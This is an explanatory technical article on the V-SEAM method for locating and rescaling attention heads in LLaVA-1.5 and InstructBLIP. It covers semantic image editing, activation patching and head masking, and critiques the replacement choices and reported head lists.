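# Editing attention heads in vision-language models to improve semantic understanding: how key heads are located and rescaled

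## Attention heads, vision-language models and the questions used to test them

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text. Many open VLMs connect an image encoder, which turns the image into vectors, to an ordinary language model. Each layer of the language model contains parallel units called attention heads, which gather information from other positions in the input. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, for example, has 1,024 heads in its language model. Some researchers look for the few heads that help or hurt answers about an image's content, then strengthen or weaken them while the model runs, without retraining it.

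Visual errors are still common in much newer systems. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, classifies 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models. It attributes 53 percent to perception, 41 percent to inference about things the image does not show directly, and only 5 percent to abstract reasoning. These figures come from harder questions and stronger models than the head-editing experiments, and Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one model had already failed. The figures show where errors are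 concentrated, but not whether editing heads would remove them.

In *V-SEAM*, a paper for the language-processing conference EMNLP, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) located and rescaled key attention heads in two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. They first edited one detail of an image and copied internal states between runs of the model to find the layers where the model forms its answer. They then masked heads one at a time, ranked them by their effect on the right answer, and rescaled the outputs of the highest-ranked ones.

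### How an image becomes tokens

A language model works on tokens, mostly words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector of fixed length. A picture must be converted into vectors of the same length before the model can process it alongside text. LLaVA and InstructBLIP do this in different ways.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built the original LLaVA around a single matrix. An encoder called CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, produces a grid of feature vectors Z, and a learned matrix W converts them into visual tokens H:

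H = W · Z

For LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and raised the image resolution to 336 pixels a side (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). CLIP cuts such an image into 24 by 24 patches, which gives 576 visual tokens (*X-LLaVA*, 2024). These tokens come before the question (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026), and the language model treats them like any other tokens. The 7-billion-parameter version combines a 24-layer image encoder with Vicuna-7B, a 32-layer language model (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026).

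InstructBLIP puts a separate module, the Q-Former, between the image encoder and the language model. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Q-Former, which has a fixed set of learned vectors, called queries, that collect information from the image features through attention. BLIP-2 uses 32 queries whatever the image resolution, so it reduces a few hundred feature vectors to 32. A linear layer then converts these to the length the language model needs, and the model places them before the text. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) also feeds the user's question into the Q-Former, so the queries can extract different information from the same image depending on the question. Removing this feature from one version of the model lowered its accuracy on the GQA question set from 48.4 to 45.9 percent.

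In LLaVA, each visual token corresponds at least roughly to a place in the image, so a researcher can overlay a head's attention on the image as a map. This can't be done directly in InstructBLIP, because each query vector may draw on the whole image. Liu and colleagues updated LLaVA's language model on images and instructions, whereas Dai and colleagues trained only InstructBLIP's Q-Former and kept its language model frozen. The heads in InstructBLIP's copy of Vicuna-7B therefore learned only from text, and the Q-Former learned to convert images into a form that suits them. The image encoder and the Q-Former also contain heads, but Wang and colleagues alter only those in the language model.

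### One attention head, step by step

The model carries a vector at every token position, which in Vicuna-7B has 4,096 numbers. The vector starts as the embedding of a word piece or a visual token, and every layer adds to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

Suppose the prompt asks "Is there a dog in this picture?" and the model has reached the last position, where it must produce "yes" or "no". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes what one head in one layer of the standard design does next. In the steps below, x is the residual stream after normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard size before each block.

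1. The head multiplies the vector at the last position i by a learned matrix to get a query, qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ. With a second matrix it computes a key for every position j up to and including the last, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the head's dimension d (128 in Vicuna-7B), and passes the results through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1: aᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d). If the key of a visual token on the dog fits the query well, that token gets a large weight.
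3. A third matrix computes a value for every position, vⱼ = W_V xⱼ. The value is the content that the head can carry away from that position.
4. The head adds up the values according to their weights, zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ. This vector of 128 numbers is the head output.
5. An output projection O, a matrix with 4,096 rows and 128 columns, brings the head output back to full length, and the layer adds it to the residual stream.

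All 32 heads of a layer do this in parallel. With r for the residual stream before the heads add to it and r′ for the stream afterwards, the sum at one position is

r′ = r + O₀z₀ + O₁z₁ + … + O₃₁z₃₁

Textbooks often describe the last step as joining the head outputs into one long vector and multiplying it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed in a 2021 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread that this gives the same result, since cutting the matrix into one block per head turns the product into the sum above. It therefore makes sense to speak of the contribution of a single head, such as L16.H1, which is head 1 of layer 16 (counting from 0).

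An MLP block follows the heads. It is a small network that works on each position separately and adds its own vector. After the last layer, another matrix turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

### What a factor does to a head, and to the layers after it

Rescaling replaces a head output z with λz, where λ is a fixed number. The output projection is linear, so

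O(λz) = λ(Oz)

With λ = 1.5, the head adds 1.5 times its original vector to the residual stream, and with λ = 0 it adds nothing. The head's attention weights don't change, because λ is applied after steps 1 and 2.

The same reasoning applies to the answer. Ferrando and colleagues write the logits as a sum with one term for each head and each MLP block, so multiplying a head's output by a factor multiplies its term by the same factor. Their formula leaves out the final normalisation, whose divisor depends on the whole stream, so this proportionality is exact only if the divisor is held fixed. Even then, the probability of the answer does not change in proportion. If a head adds 0.4 to the gap between the logits of "yes" and "no", a factor of 1.5 raises its contribution to 0.6. When the two words are equally likely, the extra 0.2 raises the probability of "yes" from 50 to about 55 percent.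 When the gap is already 4, the probability rises only from 98.2 to 98.5 percent. A modest factor can therefore change the answer when the two logits are close, while leaving confident answers, right or wrong, unchanged.

Later layers further complicate the effect of rescaling a head. For example, if a residual stream held only two numbers, (0, 4), and a head added (2, 0), the sum would be (2, 4). Vicuna's normalisation divides a vector by its root mean square, here about 3.16, so the next block would receive roughly (0.63, 1.26). Doubling the head's output would change the sum to (4, 4), which has a root mean square of 4, and the next block would receive (1, 1). The first component would grow by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 2, and the second would shrink even though the head adds nothing to it. If a unit in the next block responded only to values above 0.8 in the first component, doubling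 the head's output would activate it. Later heads would also receive changed vectors, which would alter their queries, keys and attention weights.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on the architecture, explains that a vector added in one layer does not reach the end of the model unchanged, because the MLP blocks, normalisation and attention to other positions all respond to it non-linearly. The note concludes that researchers should justify an intervention by its measured results, not by the model's additive structure. This seems right for head rescaling, since the algebra guarantees only the edit's effect at the point where it is made, and any later effects have to be tested by experiment.

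### The questions

The experiments use visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers a written question about an image. Wang and colleagues sort their questions by whether the answer depends on an object, an attribute or a relation. The correct answers are yes or no in about equal numbers, so a model that guesses scores around 50 percent.

| Concept level | Example | Subjects covered | Questions |
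|---|---|---|---|
| Object | "Is there a dog in this picture?" | animals, vehicles, indoor items | 4,902 |
| Attribute | "Is the shirt blue?" | colour, material | 2,800 |
| Relation | "Is the man right of the horse?" | position, action | 4,945 |

The levels build on one another. To answer the question about the shirt, a model must find the shirt and connect it with its own colour rather than that of the trousers. The question about the man involves two objects and their order, and swapping them changes the answer. A head that matters for relations may therefore also process information about objects. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept the questions simple by leaving out those with three or more entities, and their method does not yet address counting or multi-step reasoning.

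Three question sets recur in this work:

- **GQA**, which Hudson and Manning published in 2019, contains about 22 million questions on real images, with annotations of the objects, their attributes and their relations. Wang and colleagues took the 12,647 questions in the table from it.
- **POPE** tests for object hallucination, the tendency of a model to report things that are not in the picture. It asks whether a given object is present, and its three parts use absent objects chosen at random, objects that are common in the image collection, or objects that often appear together with those in the picture.
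- **COCO-QA** has open questions about objects, colours and locations. The model must produce a word or short phrase, so a mere leaning towards "yes" cannot improve its score.

Liu and colleagues included GQA in the training data of LLaVA-1.5, and the 7-billion-parameter model's GQA score rose from 51.4 to 62.0 percent when they did. Dai and colleagues held GQA out of InstructBLIP's training. Gains on GQA from rescaling heads are therefore hard to compare directly between the two models, because only LLaVA-1.5 was trained on the dataset.

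### Attention to the dog is not yet evidence

Suppose a head puts most of its attention on the dog whenever the question is about a dog. This correlational finding is easy to obtain. In 2019, such findings set off a debate about whether attention is enough to explain what a model does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of the field's early disputes. The steps above show one reason to doubt that attention is enough. As Ferrando and colleagues point out, a token's contribution depends on both its attention weight and the size of the vector that the weight multiplies. A head can give the dog a weight of 0.9 and still add almost nothing to the residual stream if the value vector there is close to zero after the output projection. Later layers may also make no use of what the head adds.

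Probing, another common method, has a similar weakness. A researcher trains a small classifier to read "dog" or "blue" from the model's internal vectors. If the classifier succeeds, this shows that the information is present, but the classifier may have learned a spurious pattern, and the model may not use the information.

A causal finding requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes only the head and checks whether the answer or its probability changes. If either does, the head had an effect on that question. This is stronger evidence, but it is still incomplete. If two heads do the same job, removing one of them changes little, so both look unimportant. An effect on the answer also does not show what information the head carries. A head that pushes the answer towards "yes" will help with every question whose answer is yes, even if it has nothing to do with dogs.

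Researchers first ran experiments of this kind on language models. In 2019 Voita and colleagues, and separately Michel and colleagues, found that removing many of the heads from trained models caused little loss of performance. In 2020 Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a given component, to trace gender bias in GPT-2 to a small share of its heads. In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, in which they added noise to the words that name the subject of a fact, then restored the original internal states piece by piece to see which ones recovered the right answer. Palit and colleagues adapted the method to a VLM in 2023 by adding noise to the whole image. Wang and colleagues set out to replace this crude way of corrupting images.

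## Editing images and patching activations to find where the answer is formed

To find the layers where a VLM forms its answer, researchers run the model twice on the same question, first with the original image and then with one edited so that the answer should change. They then copy internal states from the first run into the second, a technique called activation patching, and check which copies restore the first answer. The result depends a good deal on how they edited the image.

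### Why the second image should differ in one respect

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the technique traces only the difference between the two inputs. Suppose a language model completes "The Colosseum is in". If the second prompt names the Louvre instead, patching finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. If the second prompt is an Italian translation, patching finds the parts that register the language. Similarly, if two images differ only in that a cat replaces a dog on the same lawn, patching finds the states that distinguish the animals. If the lawn also becomes a beach, patching finds states that carry the background as well, and the researcher can't tell them apart from those that distinguish the animals.

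Gaussian noise changes everything at once and produces an input unlike anything in the training data. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with meaningful word replacement in text-only models. In GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the subject of a fact gave a clear peak of MLP effects around layer 16, while swapping the subject for a similar one made the peak far less visible. In some arithmetic tasks, however, word replacement gave the sharper peak. In GPT-2 small, the two methods picked out different heads, and noise gave a negative score to a head that earlier work had found helpful. Zhang and Nanda don't dismiss all results from noise, but they recommend replacement because it keeps the model on familiar inputs.

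Noise can also make a VLM take a different route to the answer. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, asked Qwen3-VL-4B to name objects. With two intelligible images, copying the states of the question tokens had no effect at any layer, because the model read the object directly from the image tokens. When they replaced one image with uniform noise and copied in the question-token states from the original run, the model named the object correctly in 82 percent of the natural images. The question tokens held enough information, but the model used it only when the image tokens provided no competing answer. With noise alone, researchers would have concluded that object names normally travel through the question tokens. Noise is still used, as in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026),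 which adds enough to every visual token to bring accuracy down to chance.

Masking part of the image removes the object but leaves an unnatural patch. Redrawing the whole image with a diffusion model produces a natural picture but may also change the background or the main object.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, looked for pairs of images in existing datasets instead. One dataset labels photographs by subject, verb and object, so they could match a puppy lying on grass with a goat lying on grass. Two others supplied objects in different states, such as modern and ancient buildings, and faces with different expressions. The backgrounds can differ within a pair. Golovanevsky and colleagues accept this because image encoders recognise objects in varied surroundings, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. In BLIP, an older VLM, their pairs pointed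 to the middle MLP layers, whereas noise pointed only to the last ones. They also used Stable Diffusion to repaint part of a photograph. The patching results closely resembled those from the photograph pairs, although some repainted pictures had defects such as extra fingers.

### How V-SEAM edits an image

Wang and colleagues also repaint, but confine the change to the region that the question is about:

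1. GPT-4o rewrites the question with one detail changed, guided by ten handwritten examples. "Is the chair made of wood?" becomes "Is the chair made of metal?" People check the results and drop fewer than 1 percent, for instance where "bright" appears as a colour and nobody could draw the change.
2. A bounding box from the dataset or an object detector locates the chair, and SAM, a segmentation model, traces its outline.
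3. PowerPaint, an image-editing model, repaints that region.
4. People inspect the edited images and discard about 10 percent, because the edit failed or spilled over into the rest of the picture.
5. The VLM answers the original question about both images. An item stays in the experiment only if the model is right about the original image and changes its answer for the edited one.

When the original answer is no, the edit must make the image match the original question. If the shirt is black and the question is "Is the shirt blue?", the edit must make the shirt blue, because the rewritten question asks about black, which the picture already shows. The table gives the size of the seven GQA subsets and an example from each, with LLaVA's answers before and after the edit.

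| Subset | Questions | Example | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,500 | Is the shirt blue? | no → yes |
| Material | 1,300 | Is the chair made of wood? | yes → no |
| Animal | 1,070 | Is there a dog in this picture? | no → yes |
| Vehicle | 1,740 | Is there a bike in this picture? | yes → no |
| Indoor item | 2,092 | Is there a mirror in this picture? | yes → no |
| Spatial relation | 1,950 | Is the man right of the horse? | no → yes |
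| Action | 2,995 | Is the woman holding the skis? | yes → no |

These 12,647 questions are the starting pool. LLaVA answers some of them wrongly even without an edit, so the patching experiments rest on fewer.

The fifth step is needed because models often give the same answer after an image is edited. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, removed objects from photographs and asked three models whether the objects were there. The models wrongly answered yes in 56 to 70 percent of cases. Patching can't explain a change of answer if the answer didn't change, so such items have to be discarded. If the edit worked, the model's new answer is correct for the edited image, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a failure. The layer results therefore come from a selected sample of questions on which the model's answers follow the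 image well, and they may not hold for its mistakes.

Wang and colleagues checked how much the edits disturb the rest of the picture by passing both versions through LLaVA's image encoder and computing the cosine similarity of the resulting features, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

| Change to the image | Colour | Indoor item | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic edit | 0.917 | 0.897 | 0.854 |
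| Diffusion redrawing | 0.689 | 0.621 | 0.559 |
| Masking | 0.601 | 0.682 | 0.421 |
| Noise, intensity 50 | 0.503 | 0.721 | 0.620 |
| Noise, intensity 10 | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.792 |

Semantic edits score highest in all three tasks. However, any small change scores well on this measure, and mild noise does almost as well as semantic edits on the colour and indoor questions without altering any object. High similarity shows only that an edit is small, so human inspection and the changed answer are needed to show that it changed the right thing. The redrawing row is also weak evidence about the method of Golovanevsky and colleagues, who limited Stable Diffusion to a masked region and took most of their pairs from real photographs.

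### Copying states from one run to the other

In the first run of the chair example, LLaVA receives the image of the wooden chair and outputs "yes," and the researcher saves its internal states. In the second run, it receives the image of the metal chair and outputs "no." The third run repeats the second, except that at one layer the researcher replaces the states at chosen positions with those saved from the first run. The later layers then process this mixture of states.

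Wang and colleagues measure the effect with the logit ℓ of the answer that was right for the original image, here "yes":

Δℓ(τ, l) = ℓ_patched(τ, l) − ℓ_edited

Here l is the layer and τ is the module after which the states are copied, either the attention heads together or the MLP block. The score for each module and layer is the average of Δℓ over all items. Suppose the logit of "yes" is 21 for the wooden chair and 17 for the metal one. If copying states after the attention heads of layer 10 raises it from 17 to 20, Δℓ for this item is 3, or three quarters of the drop caused by the edit.

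This score ignores the logit of the other answer. If the same patch also raised the logit of "no" by 3, the model would still answer "no" and the score would still be 3. Zhang and Nanda recommend using the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, which would not change in that case.

The choice of token positions determines what the test can show. In LLaVA, the chair occupies certain image tokens, and a researcher can copy the states of just those tokens. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) does this for edited regions and mixes the two sets of states in proportions of 25, 50 and 75 percent. InstructBLIP's 32 visual tokens don't correspond to places in the image, so any of them may carry part of the edit. The question tokens are the same words in both runs, but their states differ because they come after the image and attend to it. If copying these states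 restores the answer, information about the chair's material has already reached the question tokens.

Copying a state from the original run into the edited one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use small circuits to show that the two tests can disagree. If either of two components can produce the answer, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one has no effect. If the model needs both, restoring one has no effect, but corrupting one removes the answer. Wang and colleagues restore states, so their scores show where a copy is enough to bring back the answer and may miss other states the model also needs.

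### What the layers do

Wang and colleagues found that image tokens matter most in layers 0 to 5 of both LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Information from the image and the question combines in layers 6 to 15, and the question text dominates after that. Objects come first, at roughly layers 5 to 10, followed by attributes and relations at about 9 to 15. This order makes sense because attributes and relations build on objects.

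Part of this pattern would appear in any such model, because copying all the image tokens at the very start amounts to showing the model the original image. The informative result is the depth at which copying stops working. *Getting to the Point* (2026) swaps image tokens in counting tasks and finds that this depth varies with the model and with its training. The boundaries at layers 5 and 15 were measured in two models with closely related language models, so they may differ in other VLMs.

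At the last position, where the model produces yes or no, the most influential attention layer is 16 in LLaVA and 13 in InstructBLIP. The most influential MLP layers come later, at 18 and 23. Wang and colleagues conclude that attention retrieves the relevant content and the MLP blocks turn it into a decision. They support this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to a vector from an earlier layer to see which words it favours. For a question about an action, the important attention layers favoured words such as "hold", "woman" and "ski", while the MLP layers favoured "yes" or "no". The division isn't clean, however, because attention outputs can also favour an answer. In another example, they began to favour "yes" around layer 9, while the MLP outputs did so consistently only after layer 15. The logit lens shows only which words a vector resembles, so the patching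 results are stronger evidence.

Salazar and colleagues give reason to doubt that information takes the same path through the model for every question. They copied the question-token states at every layer at once, so that the question tokens carried information from one image while the image tokens came from another. On natural images, Qwen3-VL-4B's answers matched the image tokens in 97 percent of object-naming cases, but matched the question tokens in 91 percent of cases about spatial relations. The main results also held for LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5. The results for relations agree well with a late shift towards the question text, but those for objects seem to contradict it.

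The wording of the prompt may explain the difference. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers, object naming shifted partly to the question tokens. Wang and colleagues also limit the possible answers, since they always ask for yes or no, and they name the object in the question. Nobody has tested this explanation on Wang and colleagues' items, but if it is right, part of their account of objects depends on the yes/no format.

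### Image tokens that change with the question

*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) shows that image tokens not only store information for other tokens to read but can also change in response to the question. The experiments used Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, mostly with pictures of simple coloured shapes.

The direction for "red" is the average state of all red objects minus the average over all objects. The further an object's tokens extend along this direction, the more strongly they represent red. Prompts about shape strengthened the representation of shape, and prompts about colour did the same for colour. When the prompt was a question about what was to the left of a blue square, the later layers represented the colour and shape of the object on the left more strongly. The representation of colours and shapes that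 weren't in the picture changed comparatively little.

They then tested whether the change affects the answer, by freezing the tokens of the object in question from a given layer onwards. Their measure was the gap between two logits:

gap = logit(attribute of the object asked about) − logit(attribute of the other object)

Freezing reduced the gap whichever layer it started from, including the last layers. Freezing a token blocks every later update to it, not only the strengthening of its colour, so this test alone doesn't isolate the mechanism. In another experiment, adding the colour direction to the tokens of the object asked about changed the gap much more than adding it to the other object's tokens. Together, the two tests are fair evidence that late changes in the image tokens influence the model's confidence.

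This can't happen in the same way in the V-SEAM experiments, because Wang and colleagues placed the image before the text, whereas Song and colleagues placed the text first. A token in these language models receives information only from earlier positions, so LLaVA's image tokens are the same whatever the question. InstructBLIP does adapt its image tokens to the question, but in the Q-Former, before they reach the language model. When the question comes first, a patched image token may carry traces of the question as well as the picture, which is a good reason to keep the wording identical in both runs.

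### From layers to single heads

V-SEAM uses edited images to locate layers, but Wang and colleagues score each head by masking it while the model processes the original image. In one appendix, they also attribute these scores to activation patching, but their scoring formulas include no edited image. A badly edited image could therefore distort the layer results, but it wouldn't change which heads are chosen. The layer results don't narrow the search for heads either, because heads are scored in every layer.

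They give two reasons for not patching heads. The first is that it takes a lot of computing time. When Golovanevsky and colleagues patched single heads in LLaVA, each experiment took 90 to 96 hours on one graphics card, and they first had to find the right position to patch. The largest average effect on the logit difference was 0.016 at the word for the correct answer, but about 0.4 at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The second reason is that patching is better at finding helpful parts than harmful ones. This reason is weaker, because patching can also produce negative scores.

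Schaumlöffel and colleagues obtained many such scores when they patched every head in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5. They used 50 image pairs in which an inpainting model had removed one object and filled the gap with background. For each head, they copied its output at the prompt positions from the run with the object into the run without it. Then they measured perplexity P, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the correct answer, and computed a mediation fraction:

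MF = (P_removed − P_patched) / (P_removed − P_original)

If perplexity is 5 without the object, 2 with it and 4.4 after patching one head, the fraction is (5 − 4.4) / (5 − 2) = 0.2, so patching that head closes a fifth of the gap. A negative value means patching made the correct answer less likely. The fractions don't measure each head's separate contribution, because a patched head's output also includes information it received from earlier heads in the original run.

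Most heads scored close to zero. The exceptions were mainly in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and layers 16 to 22 in InternVL. The LLaVA range overlaps with the layers where Wang and colleagues see information from the image and question combine. Schaumlöffel and colleagues compared two tasks, saying whether an object is present and giving the coordinates of a box around it. Only two of the top ten heads in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, and one of the top ten in InternVL, served both tasks. Negative scores were especially common in InternVL. They suggest that a head's output from one image can conflict with the rest of the model's processing of the other image, so a negative score doesn't by itself identify a head that causes mistakes.

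Fifty pairs are few for ranking a thousand heads, but Schaumlöffel and colleagues checked the ranking by a different method. They set the outputs of more and more heads to zero, starting with those with the highest mediation fractions, and measured how well the model could locate objects. Accuracy fell far more than when they removed the same number of heads with fractions near zero. Removing the heads that ranked highest for recognising objects also badly damaged localisation, even though few of them were among the highest-ranked heads for localisation. This suggests that the model has to identify an object before it can place a box around it.

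## Scoring each head by masking it

The patching results apply to whole layers. To find which individual heads matter, Wang and colleagues mask one head at a time for each of the seven GQA tasks, such as colour or animals.

### The procedure

1. The model answers a question about the original image with all heads intact, and the researcher records the probability p of the right answer.
2. The model answers again, but at every token position the output z of one head h gives way to the mean of the other heads' outputs in that layer:

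   z̃ₕ = (1/31) · Σ zₖ, summed over all k ≠ h

3. The effect on this question is Δp = p_masked − p.
4. The researcher sorts the questions by whether the intact model answered them rightly or wrongly, and averages Δp within each group. This gives the head two scores, c_correct and c_incorrect.
5. The ten heads with the lowest c_correct are the task's positive heads, and the ten with the highest c_incorrect are its negative heads.

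For 1,024 heads and 12,647 questions, this takes about 13 million masked runs per model.

Suppose a layer had only three heads, with outputs (3, 1), (4, 0) and (0, 2). Masking the first head would replace its output with the mean of the other two, (2, 1). The next table extends this example with invented probabilities of the right answer for four questions. The intact model gets the first two right.

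| | Q1 (right) | Q2 (right) | Q3 (wrong) | Q4 (wrong) | c_correct | c_incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No head masked | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | | |
| Head A masked | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Head B masked | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.24 | −0.005 | +0.06 |
| Head C masked | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.26 | −0.08 | +0.06 |

Head A is a positive head, because masking it makes the model do worse on questions the model had answered correctly. Head B is a negative head. Head C is both, which is possible because the two scores come from different questions.

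Since the scores use probabilities, which barely move when the model is already confident, undecided questions dominate them.

The negative heads are also identified from far fewer questions than the positive ones. LLaVA answers 96.45 percent of the 1,070 animal questions correctly, which leaves only about 38 for finding the heads that cause mistakes. With 1,024 heads scored on 38 questions, some of the top ten probably rank there by chance. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which studies a temporary drop in performance during language model training, similarly warns that when a head is chosen for its masking effect, the size of that effect is partly a result of the selection. Scoring the chosen heads again on new questions would give a fairer estimate.

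### What to put in place of the head's output

Researchers mask a head to see what the model would do without it, but the next layer still needs some input, so they have replaced the head's output in several ways.

| Replacement | What the head's output becomes | Depends on the current question? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a vector of zeros | no |
| Own mean | the head's average output over a set of reference inputs | no |
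| Resampling | the head's output for a different, randomly chosen input | no |
| Uniform attention | the average of the values at all positions so far | yes |
| Mean of other heads (V-SEAM) | the average output of the other heads in the layer | yes |

The word "mean" can refer to several of these. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes uniform attention as mean ablation. *Copying Before Suppression* uses two means of a head's own output, one from the prompts under test and the other from separate control prompts.

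Replacing a head's output with zero is the simplest choice, but it can exaggerate the head's importance. As *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains, all components read from the same residual stream, so zeroing even an irrelevant head may give later components inputs unlike any they normally receive. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case in LLaMA2-7B, a text-only model with the same architecture as Vicuna-7B. A few values in its residual stream are thousands of times larger than the typical one and hardly vary with the input. Setting four of them to zero in one layer lowered average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95 to 36.75 percent, while setting them to their means left it at 68.94 percent. The model therefore relies on these values as constants. The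 experiment changed the residual stream rather than a head's output, but a head's output can also have a constant part that later layers rely on.

Masking a head deletes its information, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure, but the replacement can also give later layers misleading input. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call this second effect spoofing, and they reduce it by searching for the constant vector that disturbs the model's predictions least. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11 percent as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33 percent as much as replacing it with the mean. All three replacements delete the same information,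 so the extra damage from using zero or the mean must come from spoofing.

The choice of replacement value also affected the ranking. Li and Janson compared each method with a more careful one, which replaces the component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero, 0.83 for the mean and 0.91 for the best constant. Using zero could therefore give a researcher a noticeably different list of the top ten components.

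Wang and colleagues replace the masked head with the average of the layer's other heads, to remove its contribution while preserving the layer's overall structure. One weakness is that this average comes from the same image and question, so if several heads carry evidence of a dog, their average carries some of it too. Li and Janson call such a replacement partial because it may leave the model some of the information that masking should remove.

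A more basic objection is that heads in one layer do not share a coordinate system. Each has its own value matrix and its own block of the output projection, so the first number in one head's output has no fixed relation to the first number in another's. In the three-head example, swapping the two numbers in the second head's output, from (4, 0) to (0, 4), along with the matching columns of its output projection, would not change the vector it adds to the residual stream, so the model's answers would stay the same. But the replacement for the first head would change from (2, 1) to (0, 3), and that head's score would probably change too.

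More generally, replacing a head's value matrix W_V with R·W_V and its output block O with O·R⁻¹ leaves the model's behaviour unchanged for any invertible matrix R. Zero masking and own-mean masking give the same results after such a change, but V-SEAM's masking generally doesn't. V-SEAM could therefore identify different positive heads in two models that give identical answers.

This objection may matter less in practice. If the other 31 outputs had equal lengths and pointed in unrelated directions, their mean would be less than a fifth as long as one of them. V-SEAM's replacement would then be close to zero masking with a small arbitrary vector added. That would make it less arbitrary than the objection implies, but it would share the known drawbacks of zero masking. Scoring the same heads by replacing each one's output with its own mean would show how much the lists depend on the choice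 of replacement.

### The heads found in LLaVA

The table shows the LLaVA heads that appear in the top ten for every task at a given concept level.

| Concept level | Positive heads | Negative heads |
|---|---|---|
| Object | L0.H11, L11.H7, L26.H11 | L7.H2, L9.H27, L12.H2, L29.H11, L30.H11, L31.H11 |
| Attribute | L15.H7, L16.H1, L22.H11 | L29.H11, L30.H11, L31.H11 |
| Relation | L13.H8, L14.H15 | L0.H11, L29.H11, L30.H11, L31.H11 |

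Wang and colleagues conclude that positive heads tend to be shared within a concept level but not between levels, whereas negative heads generalise broadly. Their full lists give ten positive and ten negative heads for each task, so readers can check this by counting the heads that two lists share.

| LLaVA lists compared | Average overlap, same level | Average overlap, different levels |
|---|---|---|
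| Positive heads | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Negative heads | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Negative heads without L29.H11, L30.H11 and L31.H11 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads, so the claim about positive heads is well supported. The claim about negative heads depends almost entirely on three heads in the last three layers, which appear on all seven lists. The other negative heads are about as specific to a concept level as the positive ones. A more accurate claim would be that LLaVA has three general negative heads and many specialised ones.

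The lists only partly support another claim by Wang and colleagues, that LLaVA's positive heads are mainly in layers 10 to 23. Those 14 layers hold 35 of the 70 entries for positive heads, but an even spread over all 32 layers would put about 31 there. The entries are concentrated in layers 10 to 16, which hold 31, twice as many as an even spread would give. Layers 17 to 23 hold only four. Schaumlöffel and colleagues, using patching, found most of LLaVA's influential heads in a similar range, layers 11 to 16.

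### Heads on both lists

Wang and colleagues also describe positive and negative heads as mutually exclusive overall. In LLaVA, no head is on both lists for the same task, but four change sides between tasks:

- L0.H11 is positive for colour and all three object tasks, but negative for both relation tasks.
- L26.H11 is negative for colour, but positive for all three object tasks and for actions.
- L11.H29 is positive for colour and negative for material, although both are attributes.
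- L1.H16 is positive for actions and negative for spatial relations.

In InstructBLIP, the lists of positive and negative heads overlap even within a task. For colour, four of the ten positive heads (L6.H10, L10.H7, L10.H23 and L11.H26) are also among the ten negative heads. L11.H27 is on both lists for material, although Wang and colleagues present it as a positive head shared by the attribute tasks.

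Such a head may strengthen whichever answer already has the higher logit. Let g be the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong answer, so that g is positive on questions the model gets right and negative on those it gets wrong. Suppose the head supplies a fifth of g, whether g is positive or negative, so that masking it reduces g to 0.8g. On a question with g = 1, masking lowers the probability of the right answer from 73 to 69 percent. On a question with g = −1, masking raises it from 27 to 31 percent. The head therefore looks helpful on the first question and harmful on the second, like head C in the example, even if it carries no information about colour.

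Strengthening or weakening a head of this kind would change the model's confidence but not its answers, since 0.8g and 1.2g have the same sign as g. V-SEAM strengthens positive heads and weakens negative ones, so it would have to do both to a head on both lists.

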